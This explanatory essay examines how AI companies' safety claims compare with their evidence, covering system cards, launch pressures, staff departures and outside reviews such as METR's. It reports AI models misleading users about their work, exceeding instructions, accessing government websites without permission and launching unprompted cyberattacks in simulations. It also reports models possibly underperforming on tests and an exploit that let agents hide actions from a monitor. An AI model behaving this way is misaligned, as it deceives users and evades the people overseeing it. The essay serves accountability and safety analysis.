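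The companies had some reason to withhold details, since a detailed account of what a model can't yet do in a virology laboratory might help someone planning to cause harm. They also sometimes chose caution when the evidence was uncertain. Less than three weeks before the criticism appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A company owes more explanation when it decides that a model falls below a threshold than when it treats the model as if it were above one.

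By that standard OpenAI had improved by August 2026. In its card for the updated GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI defines "High" capability as meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. It suggests that learning practical laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for novices and names four tests of those skills. It reports that both models passed its thresholds on three of the tests, and so treats both as High. "Critical" capability includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI considers designing new pathogens an important obstacle to this. It reports that neither model passed its threshold on either of two tests, and concludes that they are not Critical.

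The second conclusion is more reassuring but has weaker support. OpenAI's summary counts two tests, while its overview table lists three. OpenAI also warns that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score doesn't rule out much. Still, critics can now identify which step of the argument they reject, which they couldn't do with the o3 report.

One system card isn't enough to judge the whole industry. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and asked for more openness where reporting was limited. A post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that alignment tests are less reliable than companies' system cards suggest, because models probably recognise that they are being tested and might underperform on purpose. According to the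 post, the evaluator METR broadly agrees with the companies, but with less certainty.

### Legal research without invented citations

In 2023 LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers, promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Lawyers had reason to worry about hallucinations, which are things a model makes up. That June, a New York court had fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Tools like Lexis+ AI looked up real documents first and wrote their answers from those.

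In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these claims. They put about 200 legal questions to each tool and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong on the law or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated about 17% of the time and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research about 33%, while GPT-4, a general-purpose model without access to a legal library, did worse, at 43%.

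These figures don't strictly refute LexisNexis's claim, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for. LexisNexis replied that its promise covered the linked citations and that it had not promised perfection. A lawyer in a hurry would have understood the promise more broadly. The study's rates also have limits, because the researchers included questions built on false premises, which ordinary users may ask less often.

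Thomson Reuters also objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong tool for such questions, Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers replied that they had asked for the Westlaw tool and not been given it. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool did worse than Ask Practical Law AI. The company said its internal tests showed roughly 90% accuracy, but outsiders couldn't check that figure without the questions.

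### Microsoft Recall and the computer that was switched on

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a feature of a new line of Windows computers. Recall would take a screenshot every few seconds and let the owner search everything they had seen. Microsoft assured buyers that the screenshots stayed on the computer and were encrypted.

Microsoft said Recall's snapshots were encrypted, which meant that a thief who removed the disk couldn't read them. Once the owner had logged in, Windows decrypted the disk, and any malicious program running under the owner's account could read Recall's database. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont showed that the database stored the text Recall had extracted from the screen as plain text. Alexander Hagenah, another researcher, released a small program called TotalRecall that collected it. Microsoft's claim was therefore accurate for disk theft but not for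 malware, which is the more likely way to lose such data.

On June 7 Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless the owner turned it on, require a face, fingerprint or PIN check to open it, and decrypt the data only at that point. A week later it withdrew Recall from the first computers meant to include it, which were due on sale within days. In September it described a redesign that kept the encryption keys and the processing in a protected part of the machine. Microsoft released Recall generally in April 2025, almost a year after announcing it, with the feature still off by default. Some software makers remained unconvinced, and the messaging app Signal and the browser Brave have blocked Recall from capturing their windows.

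### Five gaps to look for

A limit that the announcement leaves out is the easiest gap to check for, because the company has often already written it down elsewhere. Readers can search the report for words like "except", "without" and "not representative", then search the announcement for the same conditions.

Testing a different system is harder to spot, but it can be legitimate if the company discloses it. OpenAI explains in *GPT-5.5* (2026) that it generally treats that model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power behind each answer. It tested Pro separately where it thought the difference could matter. This disclosure lets readers judge the reasoning. In contrast, readers of the ChatGPT for Teens announcement had to open the system card to learn that the tests covered the model alone.

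A comparison that looks complete can still leave out one that matters. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an example about ability from an earlier generation of models. Readers who trusted the press release for Google's PaLM would have misjudged the model, because it often did worse when prompted to reason in steps, a technique that helped most models. The article adds that exaggeration needn't be deliberate, since a model's performance is hard to know. Safety comparisons can mislead in the same way, so they should use the settings that customers will use.

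When a company gives only a conclusion, a checker can't supply the reasoning, but can ask which result would have led the company to the opposite conclusion. If the answer isn't in the report and the company can't give one, the announcement should present the conclusion as a judgment, not a finding.

The last gap is the delay between a claim and the evidence or feature behind it. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model, and OpenAI added information about GPT-5.5's safeguards to that model's card on April 24, 2026. OpenAI introduced alerts about eating disorders 23 days after announcing that it was adding them. Evidence that appears after a claim can't show that the company had grounds for it at the time. To check that, a reader needs copies of the announcement and the report saved at launch, before anyone edits them.

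## The pressures that push claims past the evidence

A company can publish a claim that goes beyond its evidence without anyone intending to mislead. Testers run short of time, a rival's release adds pressure to launch, the people who ran the tests also choose which results to announce, and someone has to reduce a long report to a headline. Company documents record some of these pressures, and former employees allege more, but tying a pressure to a particular overstated claim nearly always requires inference.

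### Deadlines

Safety testing comes late in a model's development because testers need a nearly finished version. If training takes longer than planned and the launch date doesn't move, they have less time to test.

A company can truthfully announce that its testers found no universal jailbreak whether they had weeks to look or only days, but the shorter test is weaker evidence. Suppose five testers attack a model full-time for eight weeks, or 1,600 hours in all, and find none. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate for testers like them is about one universal jailbreak every 533 hours. If the same five people get four days, or 160 hours, and find none, the limit is about one every 53 hours.

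In the best-known report of shortened testing, the Financial Times said in April 2025 that OpenAI's safety testing had shrunk from months to days, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounted the following month. The allegation came from people who knew the testing process. OpenAI did not deny that testing had become quicker, and credited automation. This only partly answers the allegation, because automated tests don't replace human testers who attack the model.

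The same month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its standard model, and the new version agreed with almost anything users told it. Days before OpenAI withdrew the update, an employee boasted on X that it was "the quickest we've shipped an update to our main 4o line", according to Obsolete. The post doesn't show that haste caused the fault.

A company that won't delay a launch can also release the model with a cruder safeguard. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". In August Anthropic retrained the filter and cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%.

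Companies rarely put in writing the problems an earlier launch caused. Here the broad filter caused problems for students and doctors, but if anything it made the model harder to misuse. Still, Anthropic had announced Fable 5 as "made safe for general use", and someone who wanted help reading a blood test might have disagreed that it was fit for general use.

### Rivalry

When a company delays a model for safety reasons, it alone loses customers and worries its investors. The benefit is uncertain, because a competitor may release an equally dangerous model the next week. Each company therefore has a reason not to delay, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together.

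OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. In April 2025, OpenAI added a sentence that lets it change its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system with weaker protections, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The reasoning seems to be that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm once criminals can use a less protected one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment, and check that the change didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

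Goldman and Kahn also collected reactions. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, took the sentence to mean that nothing OpenAI said about safety was "carved in stone". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose), but was glad that it had updated the framework at all. Marcus went too far, because the sentence allows OpenAI to lower its requirements but doesn't show that it has done so. It does show that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safety decisions.

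Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outstripped its means of controlling them. Duffy and Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the company replaced this commitment in February 2026 with a more flexible framework, whose safety plans it described as "public goals" and not "hard commitments".

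Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that other companies would copy its policy and compete to be safer, but it suggested that this hadn't happened. It thought the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued. It also noted that the policy was out of step with Washington, where there was little support for regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

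CNN's report presented the change as a response to competition, while Kaplan presented it more as a safety decision. The two accounts overlap, since Kaplan cites competitors as his reason for thinking a pause wouldn't help. That same week, the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic's $200 million contract over the company's limits on military use, but Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear connection between the dispute and the change.

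Changes like these alter what a launch claim means even when its wording stays the same. A company can write two years in a row that a model "meets our safety requirements" though the requirements have changed in between. Anyone checking the claim needs the version of the policy that was in force on launch day.

### Self-assessment

The company that sells a model usually designs and runs most of its safety tests, picks the results to announce and writes the claim. It may also decide whether to publish a report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model, as Goldman and Kahn noted.

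Judging one's own compliance with a rule is even harder when the rule is unfinished. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had "ruled out" that the model needed the protections it calls ASL-4, the tier above the ones it had activated. Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define that tier before any model reached the one below, and that the current policy didn't publicly do so. Anthropic answered that it had changed the system in October 2024, and later that the policy did say which abilities would call for ASL-4. Those criteria are enough to give "ruled out" a meaning, but the policy still lacked the detailed early-warning tests that Anthropic had originally promised, so outsiders had less to check its conclusion against.

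Choosing among results can mislead even if every result is accurate. Suppose a company compares a new model with the old one on ten independent measures, and the new model is really no safer. Suppose also that each measure has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" improvement by luck. The chance that none of them does is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 1 − 0.599 ≈ 0.40

There is a 40% chance that at least one measure shows an improvement that isn't there, and the company can announce that result. With twenty measures, the chance is 64%.

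Two factors lower the 40% figure in practice. Many significance tests split the 5% equally between improvements and declines, which leaves 2.5% for a lucky improvement and lowers the 40% to 22%. Measures taken on the same model also tend to rise and fall together, so ten of them offer fewer than ten separate chances. A company can guard against false successes by naming its main measure before testing or by using a stricter threshold. If each of the ten measures has to pass at the 0.5% level, the chance of at least one false success falls to about 5%.

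Selection also inflates real gains. If the new model is truly 2 percentage points better on all ten measures, and random error typically moves each result by 2 points up or down, the best of the ten will show a gain of about 5 points on average. A repeat of that test will probably show a gain of around 2 points, and a company that announced the first result may look dishonest when it only picked its best number.

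It is unclear how often companies leave out tests, because a system card lists only the ones a company chose to report. Sometimes, though, a test by someone else contradicts the company's result. OpenAI's own test had shown GPT-6 Astra to be far less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack systems outside its task. But in late September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which Astra launched cyberattacks unprompted at significantly higher rates than Sol, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

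Nothing suggests that OpenAI hid an unfavourable result. The scenarios differed, and small differences can change how a model behaves. But a customer who read only the launch material would have concluded that Astra was the less likely of the two to attack anything.

### From a long report to one sentence

Shortening a safety report tends to exaggerate its findings, because most of the conditions attached to a result narrow it. A result may apply only to English, to single messages, or to a model with no classifiers running, and leaving out any of these conditions makes the claim broader.

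The loss of caveats builds up as a result passes from the report to its summary, then to the announcement, a news story and a sales page, even if everyone involved acts reasonably. If a caveat has an 80% chance of being kept at each of those four steps, it has a 41% chance of reaching the sales page. Two such caveats have only a 17% chance of both reaching it, assuming each is kept or dropped independently.

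Compression is the easiest of these pressures to document, because the long and short versions of a claim are often both public. Readers can compare them to find the qualifier missing from Anthropic's post on Constitutional Classifiers and the test conditions missing from OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for Teens. Readers can't tell from the texts whether the writer wanted to save space or to sell something.

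Journalists also leave out details, whether the news is good or bad. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done. AFP quoted her on both. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) included her phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" and the problem of unauthorised behaviour, but left out the problem of honesty. The reports also disagreed about what OpenAI had decided, with NPR writing that it was delaying the model and AFP that it would not release it.

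### What departing staff said

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training new models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Coxon's argument was narrower than the summaries suggested. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He thought that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

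The next day Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The part that drew more than 100 million views was also a forecast. His evidence therefore favours the company on whether rivalry had already damaged its safety work, although he had been there for only four months.

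Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, which makes it hard to believe that he was promoting the company, though he still held shares in OpenAI. The news site Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm had helped arrange his media appearances, although he had denied on television that he was working with anyone. If that report is right, it counts against his candour about the campaign. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* repeated the report and added that the report did not challenge what he had said about AI.

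AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that neither company commented immediately, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on his own account that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His view can be consistent with a system card that calls catastrophic risk "low", because the card covers the release of one existing model and Hubinger was talking about systems that nobody had built.

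David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is more directly relevant to launch claims. "I led the writing of the safety reports we published with each major launch," he wrote in The Atlantic on October 3, as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*.

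David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought the work needed. In an interview carried by WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that releasing models and fixing problems as they appeared had worked well for chatbots. But he wanted systems that act in the world to have layers of backup like those at a commercial airport, where one tired mechanic can't cause a disaster.

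Robinson also told the podcast host Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept training and releasing models while publishing warnings about them, as Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reported. This is a different failing from overstatement, because a safety report can be accurate and still have no effect on the launch it accompanies. In the coverage of his essay and interviews, Robinson did not accuse OpenAI of misreporting its test results, but he was in charge of the reports and so was not a neutral judge of them.

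OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research systems and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

People had left with similar complaints before. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He later joined Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the Constitutional Classifiers paper, left Anthropic in February 2026. He wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he didn't specify why he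 was leaving (Entrepreneur, 2026, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Testimony like this is good evidence that people inside both companies felt the pressure to hurry, but poor evidence about any single launch claim, because no departing employee in these reports identifies a published figure as wrong. People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of the staff, and neither are those who stay, since many of them own shares that gain from a successful launch.

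### A model OpenAI held back

A recent decision supported what OpenAI's reply said about holding models back. On September 28, the day before its annual conference for software developers, OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October 2026. The model handled long tasks better than earlier models. It also misled users more often about what it had done, and went beyond its instructions without asking, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026).

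Deadlines and rivalry don't always decide whether a company releases a model. OpenAI did not release the model, even though it had a launch date and event planned and the model outperformed its predecessor at paid work. The unfavorable results came from OpenAI's own tests, which shows that a company can evaluate its own work and find it inadequate.

This case may not generalise. The Wall Street Journal called it a rare case of a major AI company cancelling a release over safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), though such decisions could be more common than they look, because companies may have delayed other models without telling anyone. The timing was also unusual. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents had accessed government websites without permission, and AI executives were to meet President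 Trump the next day. Releasing a model known to mislead its users would have been riskier that week than usual. OpenAI also had a related model to launch, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released on September 29, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

Reputation also discourages overstatement. Anthropic has presented itself as the careful company since its founding, so a false safety claim would damage a reputation that a less careful rival doesn't have. On the day OpenAI held back its model, it also apologised for how it had handled one of the website incidents, in Australia, and promised to explain how it would "rebuild trust". Overstatement may also lead to legal penalties. AP (2026) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

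But concern for its reputation deters a company from overstating only the claims that somebody can check. Thousands of people will try to jailbreak a new chatbot in its first week, so a company that boasts about its filter can expect an early test of that claim. Very few people can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The deterrent is therefore weakest for some of the most serious claims, unless the company gives outside reviewers access.

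### Danger as a selling point

Some critics think AI companies are also tempted to exaggerate the dangers of their models. They argue that saying a model could bring down a power grid makes it sound very capable, and that strict regulation would burden small competitors more than the companies that asked for it. Vlădescu (2026), in the Romanian newspaper article *OpenAI susține că amână lansarea unui nou model*, described the companies' warnings as apocalyptic prophecies meant to bring in regulation that might harm competition. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the leading companies "lousy messengers on AI safety", but thought it would be foolish to ignore them.

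Vlădescu offers little evidence of motive, and some facts count against the theory. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to issue his warning, and wrote in it, "This is not a marketing stunt." Cancelling a launch costs sales, and a company would not seek a Federal Trade Commission investigation. Still, a sincere warning can also be good for business, so showing that a company benefits from one doesn't settle whether it is true.

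Even if the critics are right, companies would not necessarily understate their safeguards. The most attractive thing to announce is a model powerful enough to be dangerous with protections strong enough to contain it, and a company can exaggerate both the danger and the protections. Anthropic's post about Fable 5 makes both claims. To explain why it had blocked so much biology, the company wrote that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give "significant uplift" to someone planning to cause harm. It based this on its own capability assessments, but the post gives no scores from them, so a reader who doubts either the danger or the protections has to look for the evidence in the system card.

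## Getting a claim reviewed from outside

When the public can't test a safety claim, the company can invite an outside organisation to check its evidence. Some reviewers work for governments, which have tested the safeguards on models including Claude Fable 5. Others work for nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates leading AI models and has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025.

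An outsider may find a fault that the company missed. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehaviour. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to get around security limits. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched every fault that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

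A reviewer can also read the company's argument and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This needs less time and access than an attack, but the reviewer has to trust the company's account of its own tests. Five questions are worth asking before relying on either kind of review.

1. Who set the scope? A reviewer who sees one chapter of a risk report can't say whether the main danger is in another.
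2. What access did the reviewer have? Someone who has questioned staff and searched internal records can support stronger conclusions than someone who has read a document.
3. Who paid, and what other ties are there between the reviewer and the company?
4. Who decides whether and when the review appears? If the company can block it, the public will mostly see reviews that the company can live with.
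5. What may the company remove, and may the reviewer tell readers that something is missing?

### METR's review of a "low" risk

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight main claims. They include the claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the harm from any remaining misalignment.

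Anthropic gives four reasons for calling such misalignment "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. It says each reason alone shows only that the misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can support a stronger claim, but only if they don't all fail together. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine more than one of these reasons. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, writing that models may be more aware of being tested than it believes.

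On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

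A reviewer's reason for agreeing that a risk is low matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be badly misaligned, capable enough to cause one, and able to get past the safeguards. A company that trusts its training and monitoring might put these chances at 2%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 0.04%. A reviewer who trusts neither, but thinks the model is too weak to do much, might say 20%, 1% and 50%, which multiply to 0.1%. Both would call the risk low, but if the next model has a 90% chance of being capable enough, the company's estimate rises to 0.18% and the reviewer's to 9%.

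A safety conclusion can be right even when the support offered for it is weak, and the weakness may only matter later. Conclusions that rest on a model's limited capability also go out of date fastest. METR's review appeared three months after the date it covered, and by then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that the methods behind the report would detect a higher risk. This makes a reassuring result less informative. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that the company's methods would give the answer "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but 60% of the time when it is high. After a "low" result, the chance that the risk is really high is

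(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.88 ≈ 14%

The reader has learned only a little from this result. If the methods missed a high risk just 5% of the time, the same result would lower the chance that the risk is high to about 1%.

Anthropic had given METR the internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have overrated the monitoring, and could not have known this without METR's review. Readers of the review can lower their opinion of the monitoring, but they can't check by how much they should.

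METR also had little evidence to work from. Jurkovic and colleagues used only the internal report and describe the review as "relatively lightweight." Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and its comments led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions. Since Anthropic had a reason to block the criticisms, the fact that they remained is more informative than METR's agreement that the risk was low, which Anthropic had no reason to block.

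A company could write in its next announcement that METR "agreed with our assessment that the risk is low". The wording would be defensible, but most readers would take it as praise for the safeguards. A fairer version would be: "METR's best guess is that the risk was low in July, mainly because our models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It does not think our report can confidently rule out misalignment."

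### The earlier reviews, and what Anthropic did about them

Anthropic has sometimes revised its risk reports in response to METR's feedback. For the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and on March 3 it sent METR a revised version. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on the differences.

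Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of that argument together with an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still contains the verdict "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

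In November METR reviewed the equivalent section of the August report and again agreed with the overall rating but disputed part of the case. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The second finding is more useful for deciding how soon to prepare for more dangerous models.

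This time METR had much deeper access, with four of its researchers spending 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which McCandlish said was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research.

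That is a plausible reason, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help a rival. But the redactions left outsiders unable to judge the estimate, and one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". These redactions made an alarming finding harder to check, whereas the missing examples in the August report had made the monitoring look better than METR thought it was. Readers therefore can't assume they know whether hidden evidence would favour the company.

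METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It used that right, writing that the redactions covered some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk". The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Without such a notice, a reader who finds a thin argument can't tell whether the reviewer had no stronger argument or wasn't free to publish it.

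### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, companies kept a good deal of control over what reviewers could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies provided their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning, then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers published because they feared trade secrets would leak.

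Both companies have since announced arrangements for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its internal information. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it couldn't make all its safety evidence public because some would help criminals or competitors. It wanted evaluators to see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms in detail.

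OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is a safety lab that studies deceptive behaviour in models, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to understand how models work.

| Arrangement | What the reviewers can see | Who controls publication | What the company may remove |
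|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto it | Any part of the review |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six staff have roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR, with no veto for Anthropic over its findings | Narrowly defined material; METR may publicly question a redaction |
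| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI got a 61-page report; the public got a broad summary | Sensitive information; the reviewers could not disclose redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | The assessors, though OpenAI may request a delay | Confidential information |

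METR's terms at Anthropic are much better than those for its October review, which it had agreed to under the older rules. Not every evaluator working with Anthropic gets these terms. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Until then, two chapters of the same report can both be called "independently reviewed" even though their reviewers work under quite different terms.

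OpenAI's plan spreads the work over four organisations with different methods, so a blind spot at one matters less. But if each assessor agrees to examine a particular system, four favourable reviews may still miss a problem elsewhere in the company. Delays also matter, especially for findings about capabilities. A further three-month wait would have pushed METR's review of Anthropic's July models into late January 2027.

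### How independent is the reviewer?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR had too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR had over it. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

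Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence may be easier for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still relies on Anthropic for access. If Anthropic withdrew METR staff's laptops and passes, METR could still test the public models but could no longer examine the company's internal monitoring.

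METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, including in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. These criticisms don't resolve Gyges's point about authority, because Anthropic can carry on despite an unfavourable review. Close ties could also make a reviewer too critical. Mother Jones describes the AI safety field as a small world whose members mainly fear existential risks, and people who share that fear may be too quick to judge a company's evidence inadequate. A second reviewer from outside the field would help with both worries, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

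### The auditors promised to the White House

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The one-page accord is voluntary, unlike the disclosure duties that some laws impose. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by each company's board. President Trump called the standards "morally binding".

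The deadlines came on December 3, when US administration officials met the companies that had signed the AI accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for introducing internal controls, which should monitor models' alignment and stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

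The auditors are thus due a month before the standards they might audit against. The announced terms also don't specify who qualifies as an auditor. Anthropic said it pledged to work with "external auditors or evaluators", which seems to cover METR, while CBS News wrote of an external firm. The terms also don't specify what auditors may see, whether they will publish anything, what a company may remove, or what happens to a company that fails. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

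Financial auditors can work for the companies they check partly because accounting rules specify what to look for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published four days before the signing, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that talk of "auditing" AI companies was scientifically premature. She wrote that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that the model learned in training to do well on such tests.

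Auditors could still usefully check that a monitor runs on every system the company lists, or that staff followed up its alerts. The company could then announce that an auditor had confirmed those facts, but it would need other evidence to say that the auditor had found its models safe.

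## Judging whether a reported jailbreak refutes the claim

Most people who test a company's safety claims have no agreement with the company. When one of them gets past a model's safeguards and reports it, the company, the press and sometimes a government argue over whether the claim was wrong. Three questions help to decide whether it was.

1. What exactly did the company claim?
2. Does the break fall within that claim?
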